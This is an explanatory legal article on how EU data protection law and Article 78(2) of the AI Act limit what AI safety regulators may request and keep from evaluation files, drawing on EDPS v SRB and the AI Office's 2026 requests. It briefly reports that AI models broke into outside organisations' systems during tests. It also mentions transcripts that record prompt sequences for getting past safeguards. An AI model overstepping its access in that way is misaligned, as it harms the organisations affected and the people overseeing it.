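# Data protection limits on safety regulators' access to confidential AI evaluation data

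## What regulators see and which rules bind them

An AI safety regulator is a public authority that judges whether an AI model or product is dangerous and can make the company behind it fix or withdraw it. To do this, the regulator has to read confidential material about how the company's engineers built the model, which tests they ran, and what the model did in those tests. European law gives regulators strong powers to obtain this material, but they may request only what they strictly need, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Some of these limits come from data protection law, which covers information about people. The rest come from the European Union's 2024 AI Act and apply even to documents that mention nobody.

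Data protection limits can lead a regulator to request too little data and miss a danger, or to delete data too early and be unable to show why it acted if the company sues.

### The regulators

The AI Act splits supervision between the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the member states. The Commission alone supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind the big chatbots. It entrusts this work to its AI Office. Most AI systems (finished products and services that use AI) are supervised by a national market surveillance authority, a term from product safety law for bodies that check goods already on sale. Each member state has to designate at least one, and some sectors have their own. For example, financial supervisors normally cover AI that banks use in their financial services. For AI in policing, border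 control and the courts, the state has to pick either its data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions.

In July 2026 the EU changed how the AI Office and national authorities divide oversight of AI systems. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, puts the AI Office in sole charge of systems whose maker also made the underlying general-purpose model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's maker. There are exceptions, including regulated products and critical infrastructure. The AI Office also takes over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. So a chatbot that a model developer builds on its own model generally falls to the AI Office, while a recruitment tool that an unrelated company builds on the same model falls to a national authority.

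### What they review

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write model documentation, a confidential account of how they built, tested and secured the model. The Commission can request this documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. It can also test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. National authorities have comparable access for high-risk AI systems, the Act's term for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring or policing. They can see the documentation, the training and testing data sets and, under tighter conditions, the source code.

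Documentation is the company's own description of its work, so a regulator that wants to check it needs the underlying test records. Item-level results give the score for each test task and show patterns that an average hides. For example, a model that behaves unsafely in 3% of all tests may do so in half the tests of one kind. A transcript is the full record of one test run, covering what the model was given, what it wrote and what it did. In an agent test, where the model works through a task with tools such as a web browser or a command line, one transcript can run to many pages. Transcripts are often the only place to see whether the model failed because it refused, because it could not do the task, or because the test broke.

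Incident reports concern AI systems in use outside the laboratory. A provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement. The provider must then investigate and assess the risk. Under the Omnibus, these reports go to the AI Office for the systems it supervises. The Omnibus also postponed the rules that define and govern high-risk systems, to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so these deadlines should have little practical effect until then. An incident report may well come with the conversations that led to the harm, which can contain details of users' illnesses, marriages and debts.

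### Personal data and business secrets

This material contains two kinds of sensitive information, which the law treats differently. Personal data is information relating to a living person who is identified or could be, though it is hard to say how easily the person must be identifiable, and by whom. Confidential business information is information a company keeps to itself because sharing it would harm the company. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, to which the AI Act refers, sets a fairly demanding test for the strongest kind, trade secrets: the information must be secret, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

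A company's description of how it protects its model from theft may be one of its most valuable secrets and contain no personal data. A user's conversation about an illness is personal data, and the user's interests are at stake. Many documents contain both company secrets and personal data, such as a test report that describes a secret method and names the person who ran the test. The company cannot waive the tester's rights by agreeing to hand over the report, and the tester has no say over the company's secrets.

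### The three principles for personal data

Data protection law applies to regulators much as it does to any other organisation that handles personal data. National authorities generally fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Commission, including its AI Office, falls under a parallel law for the EU's own institutions, *Regulation (EU) 2018/1725 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018). Article 5(1) of the GDPR and Article 4(1) of the 2018 regulation set out the same principles in almost the same words, and three of them are directly relevant to evaluation data.

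Under the purpose limitation principle, an authority must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not further process it in a way that is incompatible with them. EdLaw's *Principles relating to processing of personal data*, which reproduces the official GDPR wording, includes an exception for research, statistics and archiving in the public interest. A regulator that obtained testers' names to check who ran a safety test could not simply pass them to a colleague investigating the company's hiring practices.

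Under the data minimisation principle, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. People tend to overlook "adequate", which means that a file can also contain too little data. If a regulator needs to know participants' level of scientific training to tell whether a model helped them do something dangerous, a file without that information is inadequate. A safety regulator may therefore need quite a lot of personal data to meet the principle.

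Under the storage limitation principle, an authority may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. Because the limit applies only to data in that form, an authority that makes its records truly anonymous can keep them indefinitely as far as this principle goes.

Both laws also put the burden of proof on whoever decides how and why to process the data. The regulator must be able to show that it followed the principles, which in practice means writing down its reasons at the time. Because the two laws share a design, courts read them together. According to a recital of the 2018 regulation, reproduced on the EU legislation website EU Monitor, the two should be interpreted in the same way wherever they follow the same principles. A ruling on what "necessary" means for a national authority under the GDPR is therefore a good guide to what it means for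 the AI Office.

EU data protection law still applies to personal data processed in connection with the AI Act, under Article 2(7) as rewritten by the Omnibus. This wording appears in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/… of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the June text of the Omnibus, which did not yet have a number. The new wording allows for two special regimes, one for correcting bias with sensitive data and one for regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI under supervision. Neither is a general exemption for safety regulators.

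### Who supervises the regulators

National data protection authorities check that market surveillance authorities handle personal data lawfully. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority that oversees how EU institutions process personal data, does the same for the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. According to the EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it can reprimand an institution, ban a processing operation temporarily or permanently, impose a fine, or refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. The report also describes the EDPS's investigation of the Commission's use of Microsoft 365.

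The arrangement is more complicated where one body both supervises data protection and regulates AI. The EDPS has both roles, since it is also the market surveillance authority for AI systems that EU institutions use. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, a speech to members of the European Parliament, EDPS head Wiewiórowski (2026) described a separate AI unit, organisationally independent of the data protection staff, as a way to address this. He said the EDPS was also considering new rules of procedure for cooperation between its two roles, which would have to respect "strict necessity" and confidentiality in access to information. The EDPS evidently does not assume that a document one unit obtains is open to the other. Some member states have also made their data protection authority a regulator under the AI Act, and the same problem will arise there.

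Wiewiórowski also said that the European Data Protection Board, where data protection authorities coordinate their work, ensures that the GDPR is applied consistently and does not enforce the AI Act. By March 2026, the Board and the Commission had decided to write joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together.

### Article 78(2), clause by clause

Article 78 of the AI Act, on confidentiality, contains the second set of limits. Its first paragraph requires the Commission, the market surveillance authorities, notified bodies (which certify certain high-risk systems) and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. The second paragraph also requires them to limit what they request, protect what they receive, and later delete it.

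The request clause provides that authorities "shall request only data that is strictly necessary" for assessing the risk that AI systems pose and for exercising their powers under the AI Act and the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The word "strictly" appears deliberate, since the Act limits national authorities' access to training and testing data only to what is "necessary". The clause applies when an authority makes its request, so the authority cannot demand everything and decide later what it needed. It does not obviously cover material that an authority receives without asking, such as conversations that a company chooses to attach to an incident report. The other two duties in Article 78(2) still apply to that material, as does the data minimisation principle, which covers every personal record an authority holds, however it was obtained.

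The security clause requires "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" for the information and data obtained. For evaluation data, these measures protect more than the company, because a transcript may show exactly which sequence of prompts got a model past its safeguards, and a leak would make that sequence available to anyone.

The deletion clause requires authorities to delete the data they collected as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it, "in accordance with applicable Union or national law". It sets no fixed period, and how long a regulator needs evidence depends on things like the limitation period, the time within which it may still impose a fine. The clause is stricter than storage limitation in one respect, because removing the names from a set of test records can satisfy storage limitation but not a requirement to delete the records.

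Nothing in Article 78(2) confines it to personal data. It refers only to "data", whereas the Act uses "personal data" when it means that, as in its rules for the EU database of high-risk systems. Paragraph 1 lists the interests that confidentiality should protect in particular: intellectual property and trade secrets (including source code), effective inspections and audits, public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. Privacy is not on the list, so it would be odd if the next paragraph, on what the same authorities may request, protected only individuals. The drafters may have taken the ideas of strict necessity and deletion after use from data protection law, but that is a weak argument for adding a restriction the text lacks. A request for 300 pages on how a company trains its models therefore has to pass the strict necessity test even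 if the pages contain no personal data.

Article 78(2) is best read as binding the AI Office when it supervises general-purpose models, but the text leaves some doubt. The duties fall on "authorities", and the Act often mentions authorities and the Commission separately. The Omnibus also uses the phrase "authorities involved in the application of this Regulation" for bodies that have to cooperate with the AI Office, which suggests that the office is not one of them. However, Article 78(2) refers to authorities "pursuant to paragraph 1", and paragraph 1 lists the Commission first. The paragraph's application is hardly in doubt for AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, because there the office has the powers and responsibilities of a market surveillance authority. For models, the question matters less in practice than it seems to, because the Commission's power to request further information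 from model providers has its own, plainer necessity test.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Omnibus did not change Article 78, on confidentiality. Its 43 amendments to the AI Act include a rewritten Article 77, and the next article they amend is Article 95. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Ombudsman Malta's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force* (2026). Article 78 already applied before then. *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, lists it among the provisions that apply ahead of the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026.

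The old limits now apply to more material. For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can now enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy its records and order it to retain data. The Omnibus allows the office to use information collected under these new powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. Like Article 78(2), this rule covers all information, whether personal or not.

The two sets of rules differ most in enforcement. Someone whose conversation a regulator kept too long can complain to a data protection authority, or to the EDPS if the regulator is the AI Office. Companies have no equivalent office for trade secrets kept too long, because data protection supervisors deal with personal data and the AI Act sets up no special supervisor for the rest of Article 78(2). A company has to raise the matter with the regulator or go to court.

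### An illustrative file

This invented example, including all its numbers, illustrates the rules. The AI Office is reviewing a general-purpose model after a serious incident, and the provider holds the following material.

| Part of the file | Contents | What it could tell the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tests | 1,000 transcripts with item-level results, 31 of them marked unsafe | How often the model misbehaves, and in what circumstances |
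| Testers | Names of 40 people who ran or scored the tests | Who did the work, and whom to question about it |
| Novice trial | Records of 200 participants in a trial of whether the model helps novices | Whether the model gives beginners abilities they would otherwise lack |
| Incident report | 25 real user conversations, attached as evidence | What happened outside the laboratory |
| Model documentation | 300 pages on how the provider built, tested and secured the model | Whether the safeguards exist and what they should do |

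Article 78(2) covers every row. Data protection law clearly covers the testers' names, and it covers the participants' records and the users' conversations if someone can link them to a person. The transcripts and the documentation are less clear-cut. An agent test may use only invented people, or its transcript may include a real tester's email address, and the folder label does not show which.

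## Deciding which parts of the file are personal data

The three data protection principles apply only to personal data, so a regulator has to identify the personal data in its file before it can apply them. Under the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), information is personal data only if it relates to a living person and someone could identify that person. Otherwise it is anonymous, and data protection law does not apply to it. The public consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, so details may still change.

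Information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. A log of how long each test run took is about the model, but it also relates to a particular tester if a manager uses it to check how fast that tester works.

Identifying someone means telling them apart from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without a name. In the EDPB's example, many people on a street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one does both. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, given factors such as cost, time, technology and what other information is accessible. Data can be non-personal even if the chance of identification is not zero, as long as that chance is insignificant in reality.

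### Going through the file

The names of the 40 testers are clearly personal data. So are references to them elsewhere in the file, such as a username in a file path or initials beside a score. The model documentation is mostly about the model and the company, but it may name the engineers who approved each step.

The 25 user conversations should be treated as personal data at first. The provider may have removed the account names, but a woman who asks about her illness and mentions her job and her town may still be identifiable. Her conversation may also describe her husband or her doctor, who have the same rights over their information as she has over hers.

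Personal data is easier to miss when a model has memorised it from its training data and repeats it in a transcript. A transcript that contains a real person's name and phone number contains personal data, even if nobody at the company typed them in. A model may also attach invented details to a real person's name. These details are still personal data, and the GDPR gives people a right to have them corrected. Some safety tests try to make a model repeat its training data, and a regulator should expect to find personal data in their transcripts.

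Invented test scenarios are usually not personal data. If a tester makes up a bank customer called Anna Berg to see whether the model will help to defraud her, the scenario isn't about any real person with that name. But "synthetic" data can also mean records that a program generates to imitate a real dataset, such as artificial patient records modelled on a hospital's real ones. The EDPB groups this kind of synthetic data with AI models, because someone may be able to infer things from it about a particular person in the original dataset. The regulator therefore needs to know how the provider made its scenarios.

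Scores are mostly about the model. A finding that it behaved unsafely in 31 of 1,000 runs contains no information about a person, and neither does its score on a single task. Aggregate figures about people are riskier. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total, and an internal report shows that five of the six engineers earn €480,000 together, so the sixth must earn €70,000. A novice trial can reveal information in the same way. If a draft report gives 61 successes among 200 participants and the final version gives 60 among 199 because one person withdrew, anyone who knows who withdrew can work out that this person succeeded.

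The remaining material, in which the provider has replaced names with codes, is the hardest to classify. The leading case on this kind of material concerns a bank.

### EDPS v SRB

In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, placed Banco Popular Español under resolution, an alternative to normal insolvency proceedings. It then had to decide whether the bank's former shareholders and creditors should receive compensation, and it invited them to comment on its preliminary decision. They registered with proof of identity, then submitted comments through an online form. The SRB passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, which was valuing the effects of the resolution on shareholders and creditors.

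*Between Nuance and Caution* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025) describes the SRB's precautions. Each comment carried a random 33-character code. Neither the staff who handled the comments nor Deloitte could see the registration data. The SRB kept the codes so that it could prove, in court if necessary, that it had considered every comment. A safety regulator might want to keep coded records for a similar reason.

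Some shareholders and creditors complained to the EDPS because the SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. The EDPS found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them. The SRB challenged the decision in the General Court, the EU's lower court, which annulled it in 2023, and the EDPS appealed. In its oral pleading, the EDPS (2025) argued that Deloitte's lack of access to the registration data was "totally irrelevant", because the SRB could identify the authors. According to the official notice of the outcome, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the EDPB intervened for the EDPS. The European Commission, which now supervises AI models, intervened for the SRB, the side that favoured a narrower reach for data protection law.

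On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back, but it did not accept all of the EDPS's arguments. Its reasoning covers three points, summarised in its press document *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

The Court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them, because a personal opinion expresses someone's thinking and is necessarily closely linked to that person. By the same logic, a tester's written view that a run was unsafe relates to the tester as well as to the model.

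The court then rejected the EDPS's main argument, holding that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, because coding may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. Stalla-Bourdillon draws two conditions from the judgment. The recipient must be unable to undo the coding, and must also be unable to identify people by another route, such as cross-checking against other data. If such a route can't be ruled out, the data is personal data for the recipient too. Lawyers call this approach relative identifiability, because the same file can be personal data for its sender and anonymous for its recipient.

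The Court also held that the SRB should have told people about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify them. The duty to inform arises when an organisation collects the data, and at that moment the SRB knew who those people were.

An AI company that codes its trial records and keeps the key is in the SRB's position. The records remain personal data for the company, so it still needs a lawful ground for sending them, and it must keep them secure and answer requests from participants. Its duty to name recipients does not extend to a public authority that receives the data in a particular inquiry under EU or national law, because Article 4(9) of the GDPR does not count such an authority as a recipient. This exception would not cover an outside evaluator that the company chose itself.

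### Three tests on the trial records

Whether the coded records are also personal data for the AI Office depends partly on what they reveal without the key. Suppose the provider sends each of the 200 participants' code, age, sex, field of study and university, along with whether they completed the task and the transcript of their chat with the model. The EDPB's draft contains three tests for data like this.

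A file fails the "no record isolation" test if any record has a unique combination of values. If the participants are aged 20 to 29 and come from eight fields and five universities, there are 10 × 2 × 8 × 5 = 800 possible combinations of age, sex, field and university. If participants fell into them at random, each would have a (799/800)^199, or about 78%, chance of sharing a combination with nobody else, so roughly 156 of the 200 would be unique. Real participants cluster more than that, which would probably lower the number, but the file fails the test anyway because no two chats will be the same.

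Under the "no linkage" test, as the law firm Hunton summarises it, no one should be able to link a record to another record about the same person in a different dataset by means reasonably likely to be used. The records fail this test too. Age, field and university also appear in student lists and on professional networking sites, and the provider can easily match the chats because its server logs may hold the same words next to an account name. The column showing whether someone completed the task would be hard to match on its own, because that information probably appears nowhere else.

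Data fail the "no inference" test if someone could draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from them, roughly one that is about a particular person, could affect that person, and depends on those data. Suppose all four physics students from one university completed the task, and a classmate knows that Maria was one of them. He can conclude that Maria succeeded without working out which record is hers. The EDPB suggests comparing this with what he could conclude from the data without her record. He could then only guess from the other three students' results, so his certainty comes from Maria's own data and the records fail the test. A finding that participants with access to the model did better than those without it would pass, because anything it suggests about Maria would be much the same if she had not taken part.

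Data that fails a test is not automatically personal. The EDPB offers two ways to apply the tests. The simplified approach treats everyone who might hold the data alike and, in effect, assumes that if a means of identification exists, someone will use it. Data that passes is safely anonymous. The contextual approach, which reflects the legal standard, depends on what each likely holder could really do to identify people. A company may start with the simplified approach and move to the contextual one if the data fails. Nobody else can use that failure as proof that the data is personal.

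In one of the EDPB's examples of the contextual approach, a research institute concludes that nobody likely to obtain its table of patient data would know whose records are in it. That conclusion is harder to reach for the novice trial, because classmates may well know who took part. If the task was a step towards making a dangerous pathogen, a foreign intelligence service could also be interested in a list of people who managed it, and the EDPB takes the value of identifying people into account where it offsets the cost.

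The provider could make the records much safer by grouping people into two age bands and two broad fields and leaving out their universities. Combined with sex, these categories would give eight groups with an average of 25 people each. The provider would also have to remove the chats, so the AI Office could no longer see how the model had helped anyone.

### A regulator that can demand the key

Deloitte could not make the SRB hand over the registration data, but the AI Office can demand information from a model provider and fine it for refusing. It is therefore unclear whether coded records can ever be anonymous for a regulator with this power.

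The main argument for treating pseudonymised evaluation data as personal data in the AI Office's hands comes from *Breyer*, a 2016 judgment about German government websites that stored visitors' IP addresses. *ECJ paves the way for analysis and evaluation of pseudonymised data*, published on beck-live, explains that the websites could not identify visitors themselves, but the addresses were personal data because after a cyberattack the operator could turn to the authorities, who could obtain the visitor's identity from the internet provider. According to the commentary, the Court did not convincingly explain why Deloitte's position was different. The AI Office has a more direct route to the key than the operator had in *Breyer*, since it can ask the company for it. The EDPB's draft also treats any legal means of access to identifying information as a means reasonably likely to be used.

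The opposing argument is that the AI Office may ask only for what it needs, and it can often judge a trial without knowing anyone's name. In those cases a demand for the key would be unlawful, and the Court of Justice has held that a means of identification prohibited by law is normally not one that people are reasonably likely to use. In another EDPB example, a media company sends coded information to a local authority and keeps the identifying details on its own servers, which the authority may not access. The information is anonymous for the authority because the law effectively restrains it. According to the Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), the Court also reasoned that the legislation's guidance on identifiability would have no practical effect if coded data were always personal data for everyone. If the mere existence of a legal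 power to demand the key were decisive, coded data would almost always be personal data for regulators.

The first position seems stronger as long as somebody within the regulator's reach holds a key. The local authority in the EDPB's example had no power to demand the identifying details. A regulator that can demand them only when necessary may also come to need them later. If the AI Office suspected that the provider had invented some of the participants, it would have good reason to ask for their names and interview them. The website operator in *Breyer* could likewise seek a visitor's identity only after an attack. As for the Court's concern about practical effect, coded data could still be anonymous for the many recipients who have no power to demand the identifying details.

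A regulator could still hold anonymous data in some cases. If the provider destroyed the key before the regulator asked for anything, the regulator could not obtain it, although the records would still have to pass the other tests. The data might also be anonymous if a university recruited the participants, held the only key and had a legal duty to keep it secret even from the company and the regulator. A contract promising not to share the key would be weaker, because the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as a legal prohibition. Anonymous data can also become personal data, for example if a leak exposes the list of participants, so the regulator would have to check again from time to time.

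If the AI Office is unsure whether the records are personal data, treating them as personal data is usually sensible. This may create some unnecessary work, but failing to do so when they are personal data breaks the law, and the Office has to be able to justify how it handles such data.

### When the Commission brings in an expert

An independent expert whom the Commission appoints to test a model may receive coded records without seeing any names or having the power to demand them. By the reasoning applied to Deloitte, those records might be anonymous for the expert. The EDPB's draft rules out this conclusion for processors, the people or organisations that handle personal data on behalf of a controller, who decides why and how to use it. If the controller can identify the people in the data, the data is personal for the processor too, even if the processor cannot identify anyone. Otherwise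 an organisation could escape its obligations by outsourcing the work.

If the coded records are personal data for the Commission because it can demand the key, they are also personal data for an expert acting as its processor. The expert then needs a contract that meets the legal requirements, must follow the Commission's instructions and must report any data breach to it. The expert also cannot treat the chats as anonymous and keep them to improve its own tests.

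An expert who once helped the company run the trial may recognise participants from their records. The EDPB counts means of identification available through someone else, so records that seemed anonymous to the Commission could become personal data for it once such an expert is involved.

If an expert is not a processor, whether the data are personal would be judged from the expert's own position. The EDPB contrasts a retailer's data agency, which is a processor, with a research institute that receives coded patient records from a hospital and decides for itself what to study. An expert appointed to answer the Commission's questions looks more like the agency, even if it chooses the technical methods. The case would be less clear if the expert had a great deal of independence in choosing the questions.

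The Court did not settle this in *EDPS v SRB*, where it found it unnecessary to decide whether Deloitte was a processor, as the EDPS argued. Stalla-Bourdillon notes that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office takes a line similar to the EDPB's. Mondaq's *Think your data is anonymous?* (2026) calls the EDPB's reasoning hard to follow, because the same dataset can be unregulated in the hands of an independent company and fully regulated in the hands of a contractor. The objection has some logical force, but in safety evaluations the rule spares an expert from having to work out its own legal position before opening the file.

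### Two ways to misclassify the file

Treating coded transcripts as anonymous is a common mistake. A provider may replace a username with "Participant 117" but leave the rest of the chat unchanged, including any pasted email with a signature, uploaded CV or description of a family dispute. Software can find most email addresses and phone numbers, but it is less likely to detect that a user can be identified because she called herself the only midwife on an island. A regulator that files such transcripts as anonymous will not apply the storage limitation principle to them, and it may share them too freely.

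The choice of code also affects how easily a participant can be identified. If Participant 117 keeps the same code in twenty chats, anyone reading them can combine the details, and the EDPB notes that records with more attributes are more likely to be unique. Using a new code for each chat reduces this risk, but the regulator can no longer see whether one person gradually wore down the model's safeguards over several sessions. Before choosing a coding scheme, the regulator has to decide whether it needs to see that.

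The opposite mistake is to treat the whole file as personal data and refuse to hand it over. The company may do this in good faith because it found names in a few documents, or it may be using the GDPR as an excuse. The EDPB's draft treats a mixed dataset as entirely personal data only if the holder does not treat the parts separately. The company can put the 25 conversations and the 200 trial records in one folder and the agent tests against invented people in another, after checking the test transcripts for real names.

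Even for the first folder, a company cannot refuse a request just because the material is personal data. The GDPR allows a company to process personal data when a legal obligation requires it, and a valid formal request from a regulator creates such an obligation. Health information, such as the illnesses mentioned in some user conversations, needs an additional justification under Article 9 of the GDPR. A company therefore has its best argument for caution over health information, and almost no argument for withholding 300 pages about how it built its model. Those pages remain subject to Article 78(2) of the AI Act.

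### The proposed change to the definition

The EU is considering a change to the GDPR that would affect which parts of the file count as personal data. The Commission published the proposal, the Digital Omnibus on data, on 19 November 2025. It is separate from the Omnibus on AI, which took effect in July 2026. According to Millendorf, in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*, the proposal would have added three sentences to the definition of personal data in Article 4(1). In effect, information would not be personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person.

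The member states objected to the new definition, and by February 2026 a leaked draft from the Council, where their governments negotiate, had dropped it, according to the IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The EDPB and the EDPS also opposed the definition in a joint opinion. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes EDPS head Wiewiórowski as warning that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data."

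On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed its negotiating position, which keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds an article on pseudonymised data. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says this new Article 25a follows *EDPS v SRB* and the EDPB's draft. Pseudonymised data could be personal data for a controller and its processors but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the Council would also align the regulation that binds EU institutions, so the change would apply to the AI Office.

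Some dispute that the Council has left the definition of personal data unchanged. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports a warning from the privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems that user IDs, IP addresses and other pseudonyms would regularly fall outside the GDPR. Companies would then largely decide for themselves whether their data was personal.

The European Parliament had not adopted its own position by 24 November 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Negotiations with the Council cannot begin until it does, so the current definition still applies. The Council's version would probably change little for a regulator that can demand the key. In an earlier European Union working paper, the Council's drafters described the article as moving existing guidance on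 "means reasonably likely to be used" into the binding part of the GDPR. The regulator's power to obtain the key already weighs heavily under that test.

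## Writing a request limited to what is strictly necessary

A regulator usually has to decide what to request before it has seen the file. Information is necessary only in relation to a purpose, so the purpose stated in the request largely determines how much the regulator may ask for. The other limits depend on which power it uses.

### The powers and their conditions

For general-purpose models, the Commission normally starts with Article 91 of the AI Act. The European Commission's web page *Article 91*, which gives the text in force since July 2026, covers both documentation that the Act already requires a provider to write and "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". Article 91 itself applies a necessity condition only to the additional information. Article 78(2) probably binds the AI Office when it supervises models, and if so, it adds a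 requirement of strict necessity for both.

The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission does not have to explain why it needs each item. Before the Commission sends the request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, in which it can learn what records exist.

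The warning about incomplete answers creates a risk for providers that try to protect privacy, because one that quietly removes testers' names from a report may be supplying incomplete information. A regulator that does not want the names should therefore say so in the request, and a provider that thinks a question is too broad should object openly rather than trim its answer.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, after consulting the board on which the member states sit. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can do so to assess compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts who support the office. So only a compliance evaluation has to follow an unsatisfactory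 request for information. When the Commission requests access to the model, which can include its source code, it must state its purpose and reasons.

National authorities follow a similar sequence for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 74(12), providers must give them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets, where relevant and limited to what the authorities need for their tasks. Under Article 74(13), an authority can see the source code only if it makes a reasoned request and meets two conditions. It must need the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and it must have exhausted tests, audits and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. An authority that demanded source code in its first letter would almost certainly fail the second condition.

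The AI Office has its own powers over the AI systems that the Omnibus placed under its sole supervision in Article 75. A Mondaq guide to the first requests explains that the office can send either a simple request or a formal decision. A company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the request is a decision, the Commission can also fine the company for an incomplete answer. EU competition law has the same two forms. A company that finds a request excessive can refuse to answer the simple version and, if the office then issues a decision, challenge it in court.

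Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers over model providers as designed to escalate in sequence. The sequence is only partly compulsory, since the structured dialogue is optional and a systemic risk investigation can begin without any earlier request. But Article 92 on compliance and Article 74(13) on source code require the regulator to try the lighter measure before the heavier one. The drafters evidently expected regulators to learn what they need as they go.

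### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office could use its powers over model providers from 2 August 2026 and did so within weeks, but sources disagree on the exact date. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), gives 24 August, while the guide on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date fits the press coverage much better. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. On the same day, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cited a Commission spokesman confirming the requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible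 for technology, on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

There were two sets of questions, one on safety and one on copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how companies protect their models against theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use of a model after release. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their obligations under Article 55, which include testing the model and reducing its risks.

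Reports also differ on how many companies received each set of questions. Euractiv and the Mondaq guide say that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, while The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report, gives more than 30 as the total for both sets. The figure seems more likely to be the total, because TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported that Virkkunen later said about 10 companies had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions.

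The Commission did not name the companies at first. In October, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic and mentioned several Chinese firms without naming them, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). She also said the office had sent companies guidance on how external evaluation should work. These statements are too broad to show whether the office asked for transcripts or item-level results.

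Virkkunen told Euractiv that the EU AI Office had not sent requests to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests that summer, and the office sent its requests after judging the documents that the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. That is a good ground for a formal request, since the office can point to what it had already read and what was missing.

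Bot Mutiny adds that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. The dispute affects the requests as well as any later fine. If an obligation does not apply to a company's conduct, information about that conduct cannot be necessary to assess compliance.

The first requests were titled "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about whether they are binding. Article 91 has no separate category of simple requests and provides that the provider "shall supply the information requested". The guide on Mondaq likewise warns that ignoring a request can cost a model provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Euractiv, however, describes a procedure in which the Commission can impose a fine only after following an unanswered request with a second one. Perhaps the office has chosen to give companies a warning that the Act does not require.

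### How courts test a request

The AI Office's powers are only a few months old, so the best guidance on what a request may contain comes from older tax and competition cases.

In 2018 the Latvian tax authority asked SS, a company that ran a classified advertisements website, to restore the authority's access to the chassis numbers of cars for sale and the sellers' phone numbers. It also asked for details of the car advertisements published between 14 July and 31 August. If SS could not restore access, it was to send the details of new advertisements every month, with no end date. SS argued that the authority had requested far too much personal data.

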